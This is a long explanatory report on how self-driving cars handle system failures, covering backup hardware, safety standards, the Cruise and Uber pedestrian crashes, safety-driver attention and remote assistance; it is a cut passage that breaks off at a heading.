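The brakes and steering also have backups, because a working computer cannot control the car if they do not respond. Waymo's cars have a second steering motor with its own controllers and power supply, a second braking system, and independent power for each critical driving system. Without separate power, one dead battery could disable both sets of brakes. Zoox fits two batteries for the same reason. If a battery or power converter stops working, the vehicle can still pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open the doors, according to EVMagz.

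A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, while a fail-safe system shuts down or restricts itself. Shutting down suits a factory machine, but a car that switched off at 25 mph would roll on with nobody steering.

How much the vehicle can still do depends on what has failed. Cruise (2024) set out five "degraded states" in an engineering report that it filed with a California regulator:

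| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Keeps working for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Loss of part of the main driving system | Uses the backup system to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as intersections |
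| 5 | Loss of the whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

In states 3 to 5, the car ends up in park with its hazard lights flashing, and a field crew collects it. The more of the system that fails, the fewer options the car has for where to stop, so a car in state 5 may stop somewhere a careful driver would avoid.

ISO 26262 is the main standard for dealing with malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. In CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox describes how it applies the standard. Its engineers list what could go wrong with the vehicle, rate how critical each hazard is, and turn the ratings into requirements for parts such as sensors and computers. They then deliberately introduce faults in software, on test hardware and in vehicles on a closed course to see whether the vehicle still reaches a safe state.

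Under ISO 26262, a hazard's rating depends partly on whether people could avoid the harm by reacting in time. In an ordinary car, the person who reacts is often the driver. Designers of a driverless vehicle cannot rely on a driver to react, so the same hazard may require stricter engineering.

These documents describe what the companies intend but give little evidence of how often the backups work in practice. Zoox combines software, hardware and human errors into one estimate of how many miles its vehicles will drive per collision, injury and death. But it does not publish its fleet's current figure, as The Next Web (2026) points out.

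### Why two backups can fail together

Two computers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same trip only once in 100 million trips. If some failures have a cause that disables both computers, the chance is

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose a vehicle has two identical computers, and each fails once in 10,000 trips. If 5% of those failures come from a cause that disables both computers, both will fail about once in 200,000 trips, which is 500 times as often as if their failures were independent. A third identical computer would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

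A shared cause might be a leak that soaks both circuit boards, or a mistake in software that both computers run. Unlike wear, which tends to break one unit at a time, a design error is present in every copy. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A second computer running the same software on the same sensor data would probably have driven each car into the same lanes.

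Comparing two systems has a similar weakness. Waymo's cars have two systems that measure the car's motion and check each other. If a common flaw made both wrong by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal the error. If their readings differed, the car would need other evidence, such as wheel speed, to work out which was wrong.

The usual remedy is to use different designs for the backups. Motional, for instance, says it uses "diverse" means of steering and braking. Combining cameras with radar also helps. But different designs can still share a weakness. A parked van blocks both a camera and a lidar mounted side by side, and separate teams of engineers may overlook the same unusual situation.

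### Errors that set off no alarm

A fault monitor checks whether the equipment is working, and it misses most wrong decisions. A detector that fails to detect a child still produces a list of objects on time and in the right format, so the monitor does not trigger the backup computer.

A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind, in which a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Motional applies it together with ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a standard for the overall argument that an automated vehicle is safe. Most of the protection under ISO 21448 must come from better design and testing before the vehicle reaches the street.

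An independent collision-avoidance system adds some protection during the trip. Zoox's version has its own perception software, which checks the main system's planned path and can intervene if that path looks unsafe. Waymo says that its backup systems monitor the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond. Such a system may only need to detect that something solid is in the way, without telling a child from an adult, which avoids the labelling problem that affects many research detectors.

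The backup cannot detect a child hidden from every sensor behind a parked car. It may also have very little distance to act in, because a child standing at the kerb is not yet in the car's path. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead and the brakes take effect half a second later, a car at 15 mph stops in time but a car at 25 mph does not. The backup is therefore most useful when the main system has already slowed the car.

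Making the backup more sensitive would create other dangers. NHTSA linked unnecessary hard braking by Zoox vehicles to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users. Zoox later recalled the software because it had sometimes wrongly predicted a collision.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The best-documented case of an undetected error is a crash in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned two reports, one from the engineering firm Exponent on the vehicle and one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct. Both reports are detailed but not fully independent. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and much of its published report is blacked out, while Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner General Motors, as the legal scholar Smith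 (2024) notes.

At about 9:29 pm, the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

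| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph. |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is travelling at 18.4 mph. |
| 0.25 before | The software commands the car to brake and steer. |
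| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 after | The car stops. |
| 1.83 after | The car moves off again with her underneath. |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good. |

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) criticises the car for speeding up while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. The software correctly predicted she would be gone by the time the car arrived, but the extra speed left less room for anything unexpected. A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that if the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed, instead of 6.5. It could then have stopped several metres short, even with the same delay in braking.

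The software also didn't plan for a collision between the woman and the Nissan, although the paths it had predicted for them were consistent with one. It planned only for the chance that one of them would enter the self-driving car's path. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. When it finally braked, it was responding to an unidentified object in the lane.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Yet Exponent's report for Cruise also concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These two findings are hard to reconcile, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before she landed in the car's lane. Exponent's view that most human drivers could not have stopped in time is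 more convincing, because people take longer to react to a surprise at night.

### How a planned safe response dragged her

The collision began with a human driver's mistake, but Cruise's safety procedure caused the dragging. After a collision, the software estimated where the impact had occurred and how severe it was. It should have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact with a person, but after some less serious collisions it was meant to pull over so that the car would not block traffic.

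The software classified this impact as a side collision because the tracking data it used to locate the impact wrongly placed the woman beside the car. That data came from the moment before contact, when the body of the car hid all but her raised leg from the lidar sensors. The failure to label her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the procedure treated any object that was not a vehicle as a person.

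A second error then set the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres), at up to 7.7 mph.

The car stopped early almost by accident. The woman's body was resisting its motion, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The car's monitors treated the mismatch as a malfunction, put the car into a degraded state and brought it to a halt. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

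Exponent found no hardware failure and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It concluded that the root cause of the dragging was that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Koopman puts more weight on the decision to let a car move by itself after hitting something it has not identified. That seems the more useful lesson, because software will sometimes misjudge an impact. A rule that kept the car still until someone had checked would have protected the pedestrian despite both errors.

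Cruise's staff had no chance to check, because the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before they had connected to it. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car this way in response to public criticism of its cars for blocking traffic. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and told NHTSA that with the update the car "would have remained stationary".

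### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise. Staff played or tried to play a full video of the crash at those meetings but did not point out that the car had moved again. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the dragging, and Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention it.

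California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead them. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, and the US Department of Justice opened an inquiry, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

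This matters for safety as well as trust. Other companies were operating cars that might also have moved after a collision, and they could learn from the crash only if they knew what had happened.

### The construction-zone recall

A driverless vehicle can respond safely to the limits of its abilities only if it detects them. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. People often work on foot in these zones, and a car at 55 mph needs about 43 metres to stop on a dry road once the brakes take effect.

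The first cases were in Phoenix, where one Waymo car drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, the seven Bay Area cars drove between the cones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

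NHTSA's recall report gives two possible causes. They would need different remedies, and neither would be detected as a broken part. In some cases the software may not have recognised the construction zone. In others it may have given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, and so rated driving between the cones as safer.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, resumed it from 25 June, and had updated every affected car by 29 June. The new software slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. This is sensible, because the car no longer has to be certain before it slows down. The repair also includes changes outside the car, such as better information about planned roadworks. The Phoenix episode is a reason not to assume the problem is completely solved, because the first measures did not prevent the second group of failures a month later.

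### When does stopping put other people in danger?

The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading because, as Koopman points out, the risk that remains after the car stops need not be minimal. A car parked at the kerb of a quiet street endangers hardly anyone, but one stopped in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing could cause a serious crash. The Zoox test car that stopped halfway through a turn was hit within moments.

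People on foot face dangers that the car's designers could easily overlook. A car that stops just before a crosswalk can hide a child from drivers in the next lane. If it blocks a dropped kerb, a wheelchair user or an older person with a walking frame may have to go into traffic to get round it.

Stopped cars can also get in the way of emergency crews. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A month earlier, an empty Zoox vehicle had driven through heavy smoke into a fire scene that had no cones around it. It braked hard, stopped, and had to reverse out with guidance from a remote worker (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). The problem is worse when many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

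Where a car should stop depends on what has gone wrong. A car with a failing sensor should usually leave the traffic lane while it still can, but one that has hit something should stay where it is until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath, even if it blocks traffic. Tsipursky proposes that regulators test how vehicles behave in unusual situations as well as ordinary ones. These tests should include the case of a person lying against or under the car, since Cruise and Zoox both had to correct software that could move a car in that situation.

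## Does a person in the driver's seat prevent crashes when the system fails?

A person in the driver's seat prevents some crashes. Trained safety drivers have done so during testing, and anyone watching the road may notice an error that the vehicle's monitors miss. But people are bad at watching a system that nearly always works, and even an attentive person needs a second or more to act. The person is therefore more helpful when a danger develops slowly than when a child runs into the road.

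### What the person has to do

A monitoring driver has to notice the hazard, understand that the system is not dealing with it, decide to step in, and then brake or steer. Drivers of ordinary cars do most of this too, but they know the car will not stop for a pedestrian by itself, so they don't have to guess whether it will.

Waiting to find out uses up most of the time available. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph towards a woman standing in its lane, and the system normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It would have to start 20.8 metres away from her. If it does not, the driver has a reason to step in, but even hard braking at 7 metres per second squared has to begin 8.9 metres away. The car covers the distance between those two points in 1.1 seconds. In general,

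time left to step in = (v/2) × (1/g − 1/h)

where v is the speed, g is the system's usual gentle braking and h is the hardest braking the driver can apply.

A driver can avoid this problem by braking before the system would, but will then often intervene unnecessarily. A company can ask paid safety drivers to accept that, but the owner of a car with driver assistance has less reason to, since they may have bought the system to relax.

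### How long does a takeover take?

The broadest evidence on takeover time comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies. In most of these experiments, volunteers sat in a driving simulator while a system drove, then had to take over in response to a warning or a hazard. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the experiments' averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds.

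People responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised taking over. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. They were also slower with no warning, or only a visual one, than with a sound or vibration.

People take longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over on a motorway with no emergency ahead. They typically took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 when they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. These figures apply to a Level 3 car that reaches the end of its mapped area, but they overstate how long people take in an emergency.

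The table shows how far a car at 25 mph travels before the person brakes, and where it stops if the person then brakes hard on a dry road.

| Response | Time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert driver, as in the earlier examples | 1.0 s | 11 m | 20 m |
| Average takeover in experiments | 2.7 s | 30 m | 39 m |
| Unhurried takeover | 4.6 s | 51 m | 60 m |
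| Unhurried takeover while reading | 6.1 s | 68 m | 77 m |

An older woman who is already halfway across the road may be visible from 60 metres away, which gives even a monitoring driver who reacts slowly a chance to avoid hitting her. If a child runs out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead, the car reaches the child in 1.3 seconds, which is too soon for an average monitoring driver to prevent the crash.

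Most of these experiments timed the first press of the brake or turn of the wheel, but drivers take longer to regain good control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. This delay matters a good deal if the driver has to swerve around someone, but little if the right response is to brake in a straight line.

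When the system fails without a warning, takeover time is measured from the moment the hazard becomes visible. It can have no upper limit, because a person who never looks up will not respond. Average takeover times from experiments can be misleading if they include only the people who responded.

### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and handle whatever the designers could not automate. That person's skills fade from lack of practice, but they have to take over when something unusual is happening and skill matters most. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about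 half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Psychologists call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement. It occurs in automated cars too. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had volunteers watch for dangerously placed vehicles during a 40-minute simulated drive. As the drive went on, they missed more of the hazards and responded more slowly to the ones they noticed.

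Trusting the system too much makes this worse. A driver who has seen the car stop correctly for hundreds of pedestrians has good evidence that it will stop for the next one, and looking away usually has no consequences. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on monitoring and notes that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. Researchers have found the same complacency in air traffic control and aviation crashes.

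A better system can therefore reduce crashes by less than it reduces errors. Suppose a system makes ten dangerous errors every 100,000 miles, and an alert driver misses 5% of them. That leaves one uncorrected error every 200,000 miles. If engineers cut the errors to one every 100,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses half, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. These numbers are invented. A large enough improvement in the software would outweigh any loss of attention. The danger is greatest when the system is good enough to trust but still needs a person.

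Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent cars to employees for freeway commuting. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. The company gave up on handing control back to the driver and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver.

Some owners of cars with driver assistance behave the same way. A 22-year-old man whose Tesla hit a California patrol car in October 2026 told authorities he had fallen asleep while the car was in self-driving mode, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Other reports differ on whether the system was on.

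### Attentive people who still failed to act

Keeping a person's eyes on the road does not prevent every crash. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a set of test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large garbage bag, and the automated car did not brake.

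Victor and colleagues told some of the drivers about the system's limits and used reminders to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The reminders did get people to look at the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers in the relevant comparison (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation. The drivers saw the object but did not realize they had to act. People might react more strongly to a child than to a garbage bag, so the figure may not apply to pedestrians. But some of the drivers hit what looked like a real car, which they had every reason to avoid.

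### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The best-documented case of a monitoring driver failing to prevent a crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. At 9:58 pm an Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. An employee was at the wheel, and the automated system had been driving for 19 minutes. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

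The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did next:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
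| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer round |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

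The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers told investigators they often saw people do so.

The software did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay out of concern that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce the force of impact.

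This rule probably made the impact much worse. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the system allowed, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. That assumes the brakes could reach full force at once, which another of Uber's limits prevented.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the Volvo braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it is a favourable estimate.

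### What the safety driver was doing

Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

The driver began to steer about a second after looking up, which is a normal reaction time, but this was only 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Her mistake was not watching the road, and by the time she looked up, the car was too close to stop.

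An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg and that nothing blocked the view. It estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to detect her and respond. The shorter time starts when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers on a bend tend to look along their own lane.

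The NTSB's limit of about two seconds is cautious because it subtracts the full braking time from the time to impact, ignoring that a car covers less ground while braking than at full speed. Going by distance, the car could still have stopped if the driver had braked about 2.6 seconds after leaving the curve, which is almost the average takeover time in the experiments. Braking slightly later could also have saved Herzberg by giving her time to finish crossing the lane.

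Earlier in the trip, the same safety driver had taken control within three seconds of a warning that the system was about to switch off. She failed when the system made an error and gave her no useful warning.

### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of its safety drivers using their phones and dismissed nine of them. But it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars, usually doing so after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and a performance award.

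In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second employee had recorded the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that let the person at the wheel do both jobs, so the company could run more cars with the same staff. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining person more to do. At the time, Cruise still put two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

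The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which may have affected her judgement.

The legal consequences fell mostly on the safety driver. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company in 2019. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

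Her punishment is hard to reconcile with the research on vigilance. She broke a clear rule, and streaming a show is worse than letting one's mind wander. But punishing her did nothing to correct Uber's decisions. The company had designed a system that relied on one person's unbroken attention, had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, and seldom checked whether that person was watching.

### Deaths under driver assistance

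On 22 October 2026, at about 2:35 am, a Tesla hit Domingo Gonzales, 71, as he was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old at the wheel told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. The headline of *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) presents the driver's statement as fact.

The California Highway Patrol reviewed the car's dashcam video. According to the patrol's statement, quoted by Barmann, the car was traveling at 70 mph, and it braked and steered left before its right front hit Gonzales. At least one other vehicle then struck him and did not stop. A patrol spokesman told the San Francisco Chronicle that officers had not cited the Tesla driver, but that prosecutors could bring charges if the investigation found the driver responsible.

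As of 5 November, the Highway Patrol had not released data from the car or decided who was at fault, according to IT之家's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the American reporting. The public statements do not show whether the system or the driver braked and steered, or how far away Gonzales was when he became visible.

Even a quick response may not have prevented the crash. At 70 mph a car needs about 100 metres to stop on a dry road if the driver reacts in one second, and low-beam headlights may not show a pedestrian that far ahead. The crash shows that a person at the wheel does not guarantee safety, but it is weak evidence that this driver, or the software, performed worse than an ordinary driver.

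The Vallejo crash resembles one in Arizona in 2023, when a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode killed a 71-year-old woman on a freeway. Tesla settled with her family in 2026, Barmann reports. After the Arizona crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, KQED reported. That pedestrian was probably the same woman. A person at the wheel is a poor backup in such conditions, because glare that obscures the cameras' view is likely to dazzle the driver too.

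Tesla's own data show that driver assistance was on in two fatal New Jersey crashes that the drivers did not prevent. One Tesla ran a stop sign and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field, according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026). Another crossed a highway median and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026).

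A driver can also cause a crash by overriding a system that is working. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had been using Full Self-Driving around that time, but federal investigators confirmed that the accelerator was pressed all the way down, according to *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash* (Pearl, 2026). Tesla's head of AI said this overrode the system. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter.

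These cases cannot show whether driver assistance makes crashes more or less common. Crashes that drivers prevent rarely make the news, and nobody has a reliable count of them. Better evidence comes from companies that recorded what their safety drivers did.

### Crashes that safety drivers prevented

The most useful record is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), published by Waymo's researchers. It covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving in the Phoenix area, nearly all of it with a trained safety driver. Whenever the safety driver took over, the company could use a simulation to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The paper reports 18 actual collisions or minor contacts and another 29 that the simulations predicted would have happened if the safety driver had not stepped in.

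On these figures, the safety drivers prevented one contact every 210,000 miles, or about 60% of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Another road user's mistake contributed to nearly all of them, so the safety drivers were often compensating for other people's bad driving as well as for limits in Waymo's software.

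The estimate depends on Waymo's own simulations, for which it had to assume how other road users would have behaved. A driver might have braked in time, or a pedestrian might have stepped back. The software also dates from 2019, when it made more mistakes than it does now. Still, 29 prevented contacts are too many to dismiss, and they show that trained people can stay alert enough to be useful.

Uber's record before the Tempe crash also looked reassuring, but it did not show how badly the combination of software and safety driver could fail. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33, and the test car was the striking vehicle in only two. In one of those two, it hit a bent post. In the other, the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked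 car.

Chen and Shladover found that test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human ride-hail drivers, which also suggests that a person in the driver's seat helps prevent crashes. The comparison cannot separate the person's contribution from the software's, but the unfinished software would probably have crashed more often alone.

Evidence on ordinary owners is less encouraging. In 2024, IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute examined driver assistance in Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. Unlike ordinary owners, safety drivers are paid to watch, work limited shifts and can lose their jobs for using a phone.

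### Why disengagement counts do not measure prevented crashes

A disengagement occurs when the automated driving system switches off or a person takes over. California has long required companies that test with safety drivers to report disengagements caused by a technology failure or needed for safety. Journalists often ranked companies by test miles per disengagement.

Most disengagements do not prevent a crash. Waymo reported one disengagement about every 13,000 miles in California in 2019. Its safety drivers in Phoenix prevented a contact every 210,000 miles. If they took over as often as the drivers in California, only about one disengagement in 16 prevented a contact. In the rest, the car might have stopped by itself, or the driver might have been acting out of caution. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different places.

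The count also depends on what each company tells its drivers to do and which disengagements it decides were needed for safety. A cautious company that tests on difficult streets will report more disengagements than a careless one on easy streets. In 2019 Baidu reported more miles per disengagement than Waymo, but Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles in California, with six disengagements.

A crash can even raise the number of disengagements. In Tempe, the safety driver switched off Uber's system by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. That was one of two disengagements on the trip, and it would not have happened if the driver had never looked up. The other came when the system warned that it was switching off, and neither prevented a collision.

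To measure prevented crashes, a company has to estimate what would have happened without the intervention, as Waymo did. It also has to count the crashes in which the person should have intervened but did not.

### What makes a monitoring driver more effective

Training helps people respond, but it does less to keep them watching. In the pooled experiments, people who had already taken over once did so faster the next time. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course practice with moving pedestrian dummies. The safety driver in Tempe had completed it and had since driven the same route 73 times in automated mode, which may have made the job feel safer than it was.

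A second person in the car can spot hazards and discourage the driver from watching television. But two people can fail for the same reason, since both might relax on an uneventful route or assume the other is watching. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two-person crews and limited the cars to 25 mph.

Cameras that track the driver's eyes address the failure in Tempe most directly. In the last three minutes, the safety driver looked away from the road seven times for at least three seconds, so an alarm set to that limit would have sounded repeatedly before Herzberg came into view. It would also have sounded about three seconds before the impact. If the safety driver had looked up and braked hard within a second, the car would have had about 38 metres to stop and needed about 22.

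After the Tempe crash, Uber added cameras that monitor the person's attention in real time. Such cameras cannot detect whether the person understands what they see, which was the problem in the test-track experiments. They work best together with emergency braking that does not depend on the person. Uber left the Volvo's own braking switched on when it resumed testing. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

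The person also needs to be able to reach the controls. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its safety monitors sat in the front passenger seat. They could tell the car to stop, but with no steering wheel or brake pedal in front of them, they could not steer around a pedestrian or choose how hard to brake. That September, the company moved them to the driver's seat for trips that included freeways, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no monitor in the car.

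Tesla reported several crashes with monitors aboard during the service's first months. Without a record of interventions, outsiders cannot tell how many other crashes the monitors prevented, or how much protection pedestrians lost when Tesla removed the monitors.

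## Can a person far away take over?

In most fleets, remote staff cannot take over the driving. Of the seven American companies that answered Senator Ed Markey's questions in early 2026, only Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars on public roads, and at no more than 10 mph. At the other six, staff answer questions or suggest a path while the software controls the steering and brakes. This helps when a car is stuck or the software can't resolve a situation, but it is too slow to protect a child who runs out in front of the car.

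### A request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains remote assistance with the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the cones are oddly placed and its software cannot determine which lane they close. The car sends a question to a remote agent, who can see live video from its exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

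The agent might answer by saying which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a path, which the software can reject or delay. In an example from Waymo's letter to Markey (2026), a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to study the scene. Most of the time, the car resolves the question before the answer arrives. The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. The software controls the brakes throughout, and Waymo says the requests are not designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

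Waymo's agents do not watch its cars between requests, a point the company stressed when it rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight for its whole duration. If the software fails to detect a woman at the kerb, or makes an error with high confidence, it sends no request and no agent looks at the scene. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car that has misread a signal as permission to go is unlikely to request help.

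Motional's cars usually stop and send a remote agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% now, because its software has got better at avoiding them. These are shares of all remote interactions, so they do not show how far the total has fallen.

### Tesla's remote drivers

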